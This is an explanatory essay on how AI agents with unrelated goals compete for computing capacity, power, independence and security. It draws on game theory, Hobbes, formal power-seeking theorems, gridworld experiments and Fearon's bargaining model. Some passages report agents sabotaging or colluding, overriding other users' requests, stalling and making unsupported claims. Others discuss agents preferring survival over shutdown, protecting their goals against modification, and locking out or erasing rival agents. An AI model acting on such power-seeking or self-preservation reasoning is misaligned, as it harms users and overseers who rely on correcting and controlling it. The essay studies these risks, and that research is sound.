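# Competition for Power, Independence and Security Among AI Agents Without Malice

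## Rivalry without hostility: the question and its basic concepts

AI agents are software systems that choose actions to achieve an objective, such as finishing a program, buying supplies or proving a theorem. As companies put more of them to work, agents with different owners and tasks draw on the same computing capacity, money and files. They can become rivals even when no agent has a stake in what happens to another. Researchers studying this rivalry ask when it arises, and whether it settles into a stable order or ends in conflict. Many of their tools come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field in a way that allows for outcomes none of the agents intended, and conflict without malice is one such outcome.

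Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds by what the agents are trying to do. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete, as in a market. They also warn that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

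### Two agents and one data centre

Suppose agents A and B share a data centre with 100 units of computing capacity. A proves theorems for a team of mathematicians, and B models proteins for a team of biologists. Each unit can serve only one agent at a time, so if A uses x units, B has at most 100 − x.

A's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, is to prove theorems. A task that a user has set also counts as a final goal in this sense. Computing capacity is an *instrumental goal*, which A pursues because it helps A prove theorems. B's final goal is unrelated to A's, but B needs the same 100 units of capacity.

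Let T be the number of theorems A proves and P the number of protein models B completes. An indifferent A ranks outcomes by T alone, while a hostile A ranks them by T − kP, where k > 0, and would give up some theorems to spoil B's work. The indifferent A still gains from each unit of capacity that moves from B to A. Now suppose the data centre grows to 1,000 units and neither agent can use more than 100. The indifferent A no longer has a reason to take B's share, but the hostile A has as much reason as before to spoil B's work. Rivalry without malice therefore depends on scarcity, which arises when the agents together can use more capacity than there is. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, might find a use for any amount.

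*Power* is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, for instance through control of computing capacity, money or access. A has more power with 80 units of computing capacity than with 50, and still more with an account that lets it set the schedule for the whole machine. It could use the units or the account for number theory or, if its users changed the task, for weather forecasts.

*Independence* is freedom from being shut down, modified or directed by others. A would be independent if neither B nor anyone else could pause its proof search, rewrite its instructions or assign it to work on proteins. *Security* is the protection of an agent's existence, resources and goals against other agents. A is secure if B cannot delete its half-finished proofs, take over its units or insert a new objective into its instructions. An agent can have one without the other. If the data centre's operator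 isolates A from B but can stop A at any time, A has considerable security against B but very little independence. Many writers on AI expect agents with very different final goals to seek power, independence and security, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

### What "self-interested" means

Game theorists would call A and B self-interested. In the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain that a self-interested agent has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts to bring them about. Those states can include good things happening to others, so self-interested agents need not want to harm each other or care only about themselves. A is self-interested even if its whole objective is the proof that its users asked for. "Likes" and "prefers" here are shorthand for which outcomes an agent's choices favour, and don't imply feelings.

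Such interests are usually written as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state of the world. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, Alice's utility for an evening at the club drops by 90 if she runs into Bob, her nemesis, and rises by half if her friend Carol is there. Neither A's nor B's utility function includes a term for the other agent. Utilities can't be compared between agents, because multiplying all of A's by 1,000 would leave the preferences they describe unchanged.

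John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, provided that its preferences satisfy six axioms. Two of them require that the agent can rank any two outcomes and that its rankings are not circular. A language-model agent whose choices shift with the wording of its instructions may well fail these requirements, in which case results from game theory hold only roughly for it.

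### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a common power over them quarrel for three reasons: competition, diffidence (in the old sense of distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety and glory for reputation.

Competing for gain requires no ill will. Hobbes describes two men who become enemies because they "desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy". The desires of A and B conflict in the same way as soon as each has a use for more than 50 units.

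Hobbes argues that a man who distrusts his neighbours is safest if he strikes first and masters as many others as he can, until nobody is left who could endanger him. Part of his reason is that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires, so those who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone. But the mere suspicion that such people exist is enough for the argument to hold. If A cannot tell whether B is the sort of agent that takes whatever it can, A has a reason to act first, even if every agent in the data centre is indifferent to the others.

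Hobbes also assumes that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by allying with others. Between very unequal agents there might be no real contest, since the stronger could take what it wanted. His argument therefore applies mainly to *multipolar* settings, which have several agents of comparable power and no dominant one.

Unlike Hobbes's men, who fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", A and B have no pride and so no motive to fight for reputation. Either might still punish a trespasser as a warning to others, but it would do so to keep its capacity or its safety, which fall under the first two causes.

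### Payoffs, equilibria and three games

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and the *payoff*, or utility, that each receives from every combination of actions. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

In a *zero-sum* game, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so no outcome is better for both than any other, and they have nothing to negotiate. In a *mixed-motive* game, the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Dividing 100 units between A and B is zero-sum if they can only pass units back and forth. If fighting over the units would use some of them up, there is some peaceful division that both agents prefer to the fight, and the game is mixed-motive.

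Three mixed-motive games cover most of what follows from this. In the versions below, each agent chooses whether to hold back. The payoffs are illustrative numbers, with A's listed first, and measure how much capacity each agent has left for useful work.

| Game | Both hold back | Only A holds back | Only B holds back | Neither holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50, 50 | 10, 70 | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |
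| Chicken | 50, 50 | 30, 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 50, 50 | 10, 40 | 40, 10 | 40, 40 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each agent can hold back or run a program that grabs capacity from the other, and each such program wastes 20 units. Whatever B does, A ends up with 20 more units by grabbing (70 instead of 50 if B holds back, 30 instead of 10 if B grabs). The same is true for B, so both grab, and each ends up with 30 units when it could have had 50.

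Shoham and Leyton-Brown find the same structure in network software. Two internet users can each run a correct version of the TCP protocol, which slows down when the network is congested, or a defective version, which does not. If both run the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. A rational user who faces this choice once picks the defective version, even if the two talk beforehand. If they face it indefinitely, or do not know how many times they will face it, they may both run the correct version.

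Agents need not be selfish to face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) notes that agents who rationally pursue any goals may all do worse than if they had not acted rationally. It also discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of disarmament in Hobbes's state of nature. Everyone is better off if all disarm, but a lone holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than when everyone was armed.

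In *Chicken*, by contrast, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Suppose each agent can insist on a priority slot or give way, and the machine crashes if both insist. There are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other gives way. The agent that insists does better, so each would like the other to believe that it will never give way. In a third equilibrium, each agent insists at random 40 per cent of the time. Insisting and giving way then both bring 42 units on average, so neither agent gains by changing how often it insists, and the machine crashes in 16 per cent of encounters.

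The *stag hunt* is named after a story by Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the data centre, each agent can leave its files open to the other or use 10 units to lock them. An agent that leaves its files open while the other locks loses access to data it needs. Both agents prefer open files, and neither has a reason to lock if it is sure the other will stay open. But if A thinks the chance that B will stay open is below 75 per cent, A does better to lock, and the two can end up with 40 units each out of caution alone. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma, where A gains by grabbing even when it is certain that B will hold back.

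### Three senses of "stable"

People who ask whether rival agents would reach a stable order may mean equilibrium, robustness or peace.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown call an equilibrium stable, meaning that no agent would want to change its strategy if it knew what the others were doing. A stable outcome can still be bad for the agents. Mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and chicken has an equilibrium in which the agents regularly crash.

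An arrangement is robust if it survives shocks such as newcomers or shifts in power. An even split of the data centre may last while A and B are well matched, then collapse when a third agent arrives with its own claims. Agents that learn can also cause shocks themselves. Hammond and colleagues' risk factors include the feedback loops that start when systems adapt to one another.

Hobbes set a demanding test for peace. He defined war as the known disposition to fight during all the time when there is no assurance to the contrary. He compared it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days, not just a shower or two.

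Suppose A and B each keep a program ready to erase the other's work if the other strikes first. Neither gains by striking, so the standoff is an equilibrium. It is not robust, because once B moves its backups out of A's reach, A's threat no longer restrains it. It is also not peace. Hobbes described kings in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and called this a posture of war. But he granted that it protects the industry of the kings' subjects and so spares them the misery of a war among individuals. An armed standoff in the data centre might similarly leave most of the capacity for work on theorems and proteins.

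Peace can also exist without being an equilibrium. If A and B hold back only because neither has discovered how to grab, the peace lasts until one of them does.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal arguments about goals start from an idealised agent and prove what it would seek. They can establish that a pattern holds across a great many goals, but not that a given product resembles the idealised agent. Models of bargaining and security show the conditions under which rivals settle or fight. As the three games illustrate, a change in the payoffs, which the modeller has to supply, can reverse the result. Models of selection track which dispositions spread through a population when developers, users or markets keep some agents and drop others. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about what gets an agent kept.

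In controlled experiments, researchers place actual language models in contests they have designed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of the company's Claude agents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026), one experiment gave three agents contradictory instructions for the same software project without telling any of them about the others. None was instructed to be hostile, yet each took the others to be obstructing its work, an example of what Hobbes called diffidence.

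*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied a situation closer to that of A and B. Agents representing different simulated users had to share resources such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, but others stalled or made unsupported claims about people, so rivalry may not explain all of the loss. Experiments like these can show that a behaviour occurs and, by changing one condition at a time, what causes it, but not how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

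For that, researchers have to observe deployed software, where nobody controls the conditions and causes are hard to isolate. The record is also short. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that systems of many advanced agents were rare, or confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. In August 2026 Anthropic still described true multiagent systems as in their infancy, and reported that agents work well with one another as tools but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

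## Why unrelated goals can make agents rivals

Agents with unrelated goals will clash only if they need some of the same things. The claim that they usually do goes back to papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), according to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, because it cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips if it no longer exists. A paperclip maker also has a reason to protect its current goal, because there would probably be fewer paperclips if someone changed that goal to minimizing their number. Money, energy, computing capacity, information and better reasoning help with most projects. Bostrom calls such things convergent because having them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents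 would probably pursue them.

Nothing on this list involves a second agent. But in the data centre, B could threaten A's security, so A's reasons to survive, gather resources and protect its goal also become reasons to guard against B. This is true only if the two agents can affect each other. If they ran in two halves of a universe that could not exchange signals, A would gain nothing by weakening B, however useful power was to A in its own half.

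A theorem prover and a protein modeller both use processors, which is clear without a general thesis that agents with different goals seek the same resources. The thesis matters when agents' goals are unknown, because it would give a reason to expect conflict before anyone has examined those goals.

### A formal measure of power

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises. They model the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, a finite set of states in which each action leads to a next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and stands for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Their measure of the power that a state gives an agent is

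POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, so agents with a higher γ are more far-sighted. V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. E is the average over possible reward functions, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total into a reward per step. Without this factor, POWER would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

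Suppose A must choose between two contracts for processor time. The flexible contract lets it settle permanently into any one of three projects, while the fixed contract allows only a fourth project. Each project's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the contracts themselves carry no reward. If A settles into a project with reward r, it collects γr + γ²r + γ³r + ..., for a total of γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, so the POWER of a contract is the average reward of the best project it allows. The best of three rewards averages 3/4 and a single reward averages 1/2, so the flexible contract has a POWER of 0.75 and the fixed contract 0.5.

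A would still sign the fixed contract under a quarter of its possible goals, because each of the four projects is equally likely to be the best. POWER is an average over the goals an agent might have had, so it doesn't determine which contract an agent with a particular goal would prefer.

### What the theorems assume and prove

Thorstad illustrates the theorems with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut itself down. It cannot undo any of these choices. In the right-hand room, it can move between two states and stay in either indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent cannot stay in one of them. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself.

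Turner and colleagues compare such places by how often each policy would take the agent to each state, counting later visits less. One state offers at least as many options as another if it allows all the same patterns of visits after some pairs of states swap labels. By this definition, the right-hand room's options include a copy of the left-hand room's, which include a copy of shutdown's.

Their first theorem is that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. "Most" has a technical meaning here. If you take any set of beliefs about which of finitely many reward functions the agent has, and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other state. The second theorem is that if two actions lead into separate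 regions that the agent could not otherwise reach, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal under most shuffles. So most reward functions favour the right-hand room over the left, and either room over shutdown.

These proofs assume a single agent that acts optimally. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for far-sighted agents, optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

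The results also depend on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose the description of each state includes a log of everything the agent has tried to do, and the log keeps recording commands after shutdown, when they have no effect. Every state then leads to the same number of other states, and if rewards vary independently from state to state, all states have the same POWER. Survival appears to have no advantage over shutdown under this description, even though the machine itself hasn't changed.

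Turner came to doubt that this work has much bearing on real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to a related essay, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling its narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals. In training, reward is mostly a signal for adjusting the network, and the trained system need not be trying to collect it.

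### From useful to sought

Bostrom's definition combines two claims that Thorstad separates. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes much the same distinction between a convergent instrumental value thesis, about what would be useful, and an instrumental convergence thesis, about what agents would pursue.

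Thorstad argues that the second claim does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, even if deleting B's jobs would let A prove more theorems, A might leave them alone because it also gives weight to the operator's rules.

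Thorstad mainly disputes a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Agents can be rivals without seeking that much power. If A and B each request 60 of the 100 units, they are rivals even if both would accept whatever the operator decided. Thorstad grants that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. His objections therefore apply less to whether agents would compete than to what they would be willing to do to win.

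One of Thorstad's objections is to counting options. Suppose an engineer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in various ways. With nine connected states and the random rewards used above, Dreamland has a POWER of 0.9, more than the flexible contract. Either most agents would retire to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

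A defender of the theorems could accept the second alternative and count only the options that agents have reason to tell apart. An extra 50 units of computing capacity would count for A, because they would let A finish a proof it otherwise couldn't. This reply is reasonable, but it requires knowing something about A's goal, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

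Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards show anything about how an actual agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle would swap the two numbers, but that does not mean he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime. He argues that if training gives AI agents a fair grasp of human values, their goals are not randomly assigned either.

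As support, he reports a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would behave, since it can answer a hypothetical question well and still act differently when it has real tools and a task to finish. Experiments in which models face replacement test behaviour more directly. Competition among developers might also select for power-seeking that no one deliberately trained into the models.

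Tarsney defends a more modest version of the claim, and his proofs do not assume that rewards add up over time. He models choices as a tree whose branches end in outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He considers a "random agent" that maximises expected utility. Its utility function comes from a process that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences, except that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

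If one branch offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it and will accept some small risk or loss to do so. Survival fits this pattern with a little idealisation, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources such as money and computing capacity might extend the set in every direction, although Tarsney considers that a bigger idealisation. Dreamland does not undermine these two results, because they depend on comparing the lotteries themselves, without substituting one outcome for another.

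Gallow warns that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that his proofs are fairly elementary, but answers that they still show when an agent would take risks to gain more power, and that they cover survival and information as special cases.

Tarsney acknowledges that one set of lotteries rarely contains another. Most real actions open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no ranking by power can then predict the choice in every case. For example, an agent might choose between two branches with the same four possible outcomes. The first branch lets it rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that gives three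 outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0 can expect 1 from the first branch and 5/6 from the second. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0 can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The first agent therefore prefers protection against the worst outcome, while the second prefers a better chance of the best one. In the data centre, the first might spend its budget on guarding its files and the second on more processors, in which case they would compete less than two agents of the same type.

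Tarsney also considers agents with a built-in aversion to seeking power. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think this aversion no more likely than an attraction to power, so on balance the tendency to seek power remains. Thorstad's best reply is that developers do know something about an agent's preferences, because they chose its training data and instructions. Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals are random or nearly random. The two philosophers disagree mainly about what to expect by default, which depends on how much training reveals about an agent's values in new situations.

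Gallow finds that rational agents may lean towards keeping their options open, but he does not count power among the convergent goals. Removing other parties can close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. If A erased B, A would gain B's units but could no longer buy anything from B or ask B to do anything.

Tarsney argues that almost any agent that maximises expected utility would find near-absolute power tempting, unless it was already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. He expects convergence on power-seeking to be relatively little help in predicting behaviour in a complex multipolar world, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is risky. The prediction is therefore weakest for agents of comparable strength, the ones Hobbes had in mind.

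### When one agent's power costs another

Power, as Tarsney defines it, is not always scarce. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one friend can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when seeking power becomes seeking to make other agents weak.

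Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, had solved part of this problem. They use a *Bayesian game*, in which each agent has a private type that determines what it wants. All agents know how likely each combination of types is, and they choose their actions at the same time. If σ is the full list of the agents' strategies, the POWER of agent i is

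POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the agent's type, aᵢ its action and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else. The function f gives the reward that the agent can expect from an action given its type and those strategies. The formula takes the best action for each type and averages over the types. In plain words, an agent's POWER is how well it could do, across the goals it might have, if the others carried on as they are.

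Their theorem covers *constant-sum* games, in which the agents' rewards always add up to the same total c. The sum of the agents' POWER is then at least c, and it equals c exactly when their strategies form an equilibrium. This is because an agent's best response earns it at least as much as its actual strategy does, so the best-response rewards of all the agents add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if every agent is already playing a best response, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

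Suppose B hides a job in one of two memory banks and A searches one of them. If A finds the job, it takes over all 100 units. Otherwise, B keeps them. If B always uses the first bank and A always searches it, A's best response is to keep searching there, so A's POWER is 100. B's best response is to switch to the second bank, so its POWER is also 100. Their POWER adds up to 200, although they are competing for only 100 units. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 50 from any action, and the sum falls to 100. Stavrianos and Turner give the example of two beginners at chess, either of whom could win by playing well against the other's bad moves.

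They conclude that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities, because skilled agents don't make mistakes that others can gain from. In the comments on their article, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that it is odd for total power to be greatest when everyone plays badly, and proposed measuring each agent's share of the total. Turner replied that the total reflects something real, because agents who play better are harder to exploit.

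The theorem covers constant-sum games, which are contests by definition, so it does not show that unrelated goals make agents rivals. It describes A and B only while capacity is scarce and none is wasted. For other games, Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that one agent's gain in power tends to reduce others' power more as their interests diverge. They suspect that agents with identical rewards could all have their maximum POWER at once.

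The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which a driver can bully his opponent into swerving by convincingly threatening to tear off his own steering wheel. POWER takes the opponent's strategy as given, so it doesn't count the ability to change that strategy.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about power-seeking AI, remarks that competition gives agents a reason to control whatever would be useful to their opponents. Suppose the data centre has a chip that speeds up protein models but is useless for A's work on theorems. If B could trade time on the chip for ordinary processors, A could compete better for those processors by controlling the chip itself. A rivalry over one resource can therefore spread to things that only one side needs.

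### Two learners on a grid

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, published experiments on agents whose goals are neither shared nor opposed. The agents move one step at a time on boards of cells called *gridworlds*. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI, but the model distinguishes them only by the order in which they learn, so it applies equally to a slow-learning and a fast-learning AI agent.

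1. The fast learner moves at random. The slow learner works out its best policy in that environment, once for each of many sampled reward functions.
2. The experimenters freeze the slow learner's policies. The fast learner then works out its own best policy against each of them, using its own sampled reward functions.
3. For every pair of positions on the board, the experimenters average how well each agent does over all the pairs of reward functions. The averages are the agents' POWERs.

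The slow learner therefore enters the final stage with a policy suited to when the other agent only wandered around. The fast learner's policy is the best possible reply to the slow learner's policy.

Two agents on a three-by-three board can occupy 81 pairs of positions. Harris first gave both agents identical rewards, and their POWERs were identical too. The slow learner had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the fast learner was in the centre (0.9206) than when they swapped places (0.9139), because its better-informed partner could make more use of the centre. Harris then drew the agents' rewards independently, so their goals were unrelated. The correlation between their POWERs fell to about −0.5. On average, positions that were good for one agent were now bad for the other, even though neither could block the other's path. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

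The way he defined the rewards explains much of this result. Each reward belongs to a pair of positions, so when the fast learner moves, the slow learner faces a new set of rewards across the whole board. Although their goals are unrelated, each agent therefore cares where the other stands. With more options, the fast learner can steer both of them towards pairs that it values, which are no better than random for the slow learner. In the data centre, by contrast, A's utility contains no term for B. Harris's experiment therefore shows that unrelated preferences over a shared situation can be enough to make agents compete, but not that agents like A and B would compete without a scarce resource.

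Harris also measured how closely the agents' rewards had to agree to remove the conflict. With some probability he gave the agents identical rewards, and otherwise drew their rewards independently. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. This figure depends on how he mixed the two cases, so it would not carry over to other settings.

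The larger experiment uses a maze of 31 cells, which gives 961 pairs of positions because the agents may share a cell. All the goals are independent. Short-sighted agents get most of their POWER at junctions, where they can choose between several moves. The slow learner does worst when the fast learner is at a junction, and best when it is at a junction itself and the fast learner is in a dead end. Central positions matter more to far-sighted agents, which can reach the rest of the maze from there. The two agents' POWERs are negatively correlated in both cases, but less strongly for the far-sighted pair. The slow learner's position hardly affects the fast learner's POWER, apparently because the fast learner can exploit a fixed policy from almost anywhere.

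Harris then forbade the agents to share a cell, which leaves 930 pairs of positions. This reduced conflict among short-sighted agents, even though an agent standing in a corridor now blocks it. When the two stand side by side, each takes away one of the other's next moves, and an agent that looks only a step or two ahead loses a good part of its POWER. Both therefore benefit from staying apart, and this shared interest brought the correlation closer to zero, though it remained negative.

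The same rule made conflict worse between far-sighted agents. Losing a single move matters little to them, but being stuck matters a lot, and the maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. The fast learner's POWER is highest where it can shut the slow learner in there, and the slow learner's POWER is very low in those positions. With the other agent confined, the fast learner presumably has more control over which pairs of positions come up. When Harris varied the discount factor, he was surprised to find that blocking became valuable fairly abruptly above a certain level of far-sightedness. Foresight made conflict worse here because an agent could gain by confining the other. Without the rule, the far-sighted pair had been less at odds than the short-sighted pair.

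### What toy worlds cannot show

Harris describes his findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They show that independent goals can produce opposed interests in very simple environments, but not how often this happens in richer ones. He reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments he had run, and in early tests the fast learner's starting policy affected the results fairly strongly.

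A correlation across all positions can also hide competition over what matters most to the agents. Two friends playing Minecraft may each benefit from nearly everything the other builds, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold. Their POWERs could be positively correlated over the whole game even while they compete for that block.

The frozen policy is the largest departure from a contest between comparable agents. Harris froze one agent because, if both kept adapting, their POWER would depend on which equilibrium they reached, and many games have several. In the version of chicken described earlier, A gets 70, 30 or 42 depending on the equilibrium, so no single number measures its power. Freezing one agent removes this ambiguity, but it also decides which agent will be dominant. The fast learner then faces no uncertainty about the other agent, because it optimises against that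 agent's exact policy. Two agents with identical goals might still arm themselves if neither could tell what the other would do, and the model can't represent that. Once frozen, the slow learner can't learn to avoid the dead end, block the fast learner in return or offer it something in exchange for a way out.

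## Why rivals usually gain from a deal, and how deals fail

Harris's slow learner had no way to negotiate. Agents that can negotiate usually have a good alternative to fighting, because a fight uses up some of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995) made an influential version of this argument in a political science paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He asked why states go to war when both sides know beforehand that they will suffer losses. His model assumes nothing about human nature, so it also applies to A and B.

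### The range of deals

Suppose A and B can fight over the 100 units, for instance by trying to lock each other out of the machine, and the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 units and less than 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

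In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c(A) and c(B) be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both agents prefer a settlement to a fight if A's share lies between

p − c(A) and p + c(B)

Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. Its width is the 20 units that the agents save between them by settling instead of fighting. Its position depends on how likely each agent is to win, not on need or fairness. At the present odds, an even split is only just acceptable to A. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.75, A could expect 65 units from a fight and would reject an even split.

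To explain a fight, then, we have to identify what prevents a deal. An agent's expectation of gain isn't enough. If A had only 40 units, it would do better by fighting than by leaving things as they are, but B could hand over another 15 units and keep 45, which is more than the 30 it can expect from a fight. The absence of anyone to stop them isn't enough either. Fearon accepts that war is possible because no authority stands above states, but he objects that this doesn't explain why two rational sides would accept the losses of a fight when they could agree on terms that reflect its likely result and avoid those losses.

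Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There is a true probability that A would win, even if the agents don't know it. Neither agent likes gambling, so each would take half the prize over a coin toss for all of it. And the agents can divide the prize however they like.

An agent could violate the second assumption without malice. If A is working on a proof that needs at least 80 units, a settlement of 60 is worth nothing to it, and it might prefer a fight that it wins 60 per cent of the time. But Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that rivals who like gambling could hold a lottery instead of fighting. A lottery that A wins 65 per cent of the time would suit both agents, because A's chance of finishing the proof goes up and B can expect 35 units instead of 30.

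### What a rival keeps to itself

Now suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. B may be strong, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. A thinks the two are equally likely, but B knows which is true. Each side still loses 10 units by fighting, so a strong B can expect 50 units from a fight and a weak B only 10. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights.

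| A's offer to B | What A gets if B is weak | What A gets if B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 units | 90 | 30, after a fight | 60 |

The generous offer is safe because B accepts it whether it is weak or strong. The low offer brings a one-half chance of a fight, but A does better with it on average, so A makes the low offer. It would do the same whenever it put the chance that B is weak above one-third. If B turns out to be strong, the two agents fight even though both would have preferred any split that gave B between 50 and 70 units. Powell describes A's problem as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer makes a fight less likely but leaves A with less if B would have settled for a smaller one.

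Someone who knew the whole set-up could predict A's offer but not whether a fight would follow. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues more generally that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

A can't find out whether B is strong by asking, because a weak B would gain 40 units by persuading A that it was strong, so it would also say yes. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements don't directly affect either side's payoffs and A doesn't choose its demands at random, A will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war will stay the same.

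A signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice or risk that a weak agent would be unwilling to accept. For states, Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Some of the most convincing signals, such as mobilisation, work because they carry a real risk of war, which a determined state fears less than an irresolute one. In the example above, a strong B also has no reason to make that sacrifice or take that risk. If A learned that B was strong, it would raise its offer only to 50, which B can already expect from fighting. Only A would gain from B's honesty, with its average rising from 60 to 70.

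Proving one's strength can also reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, B might know of a flaw in the data centre's scheduling software that would let it beat A. If B demonstrates the flaw to A during negotiations, A can repair it.

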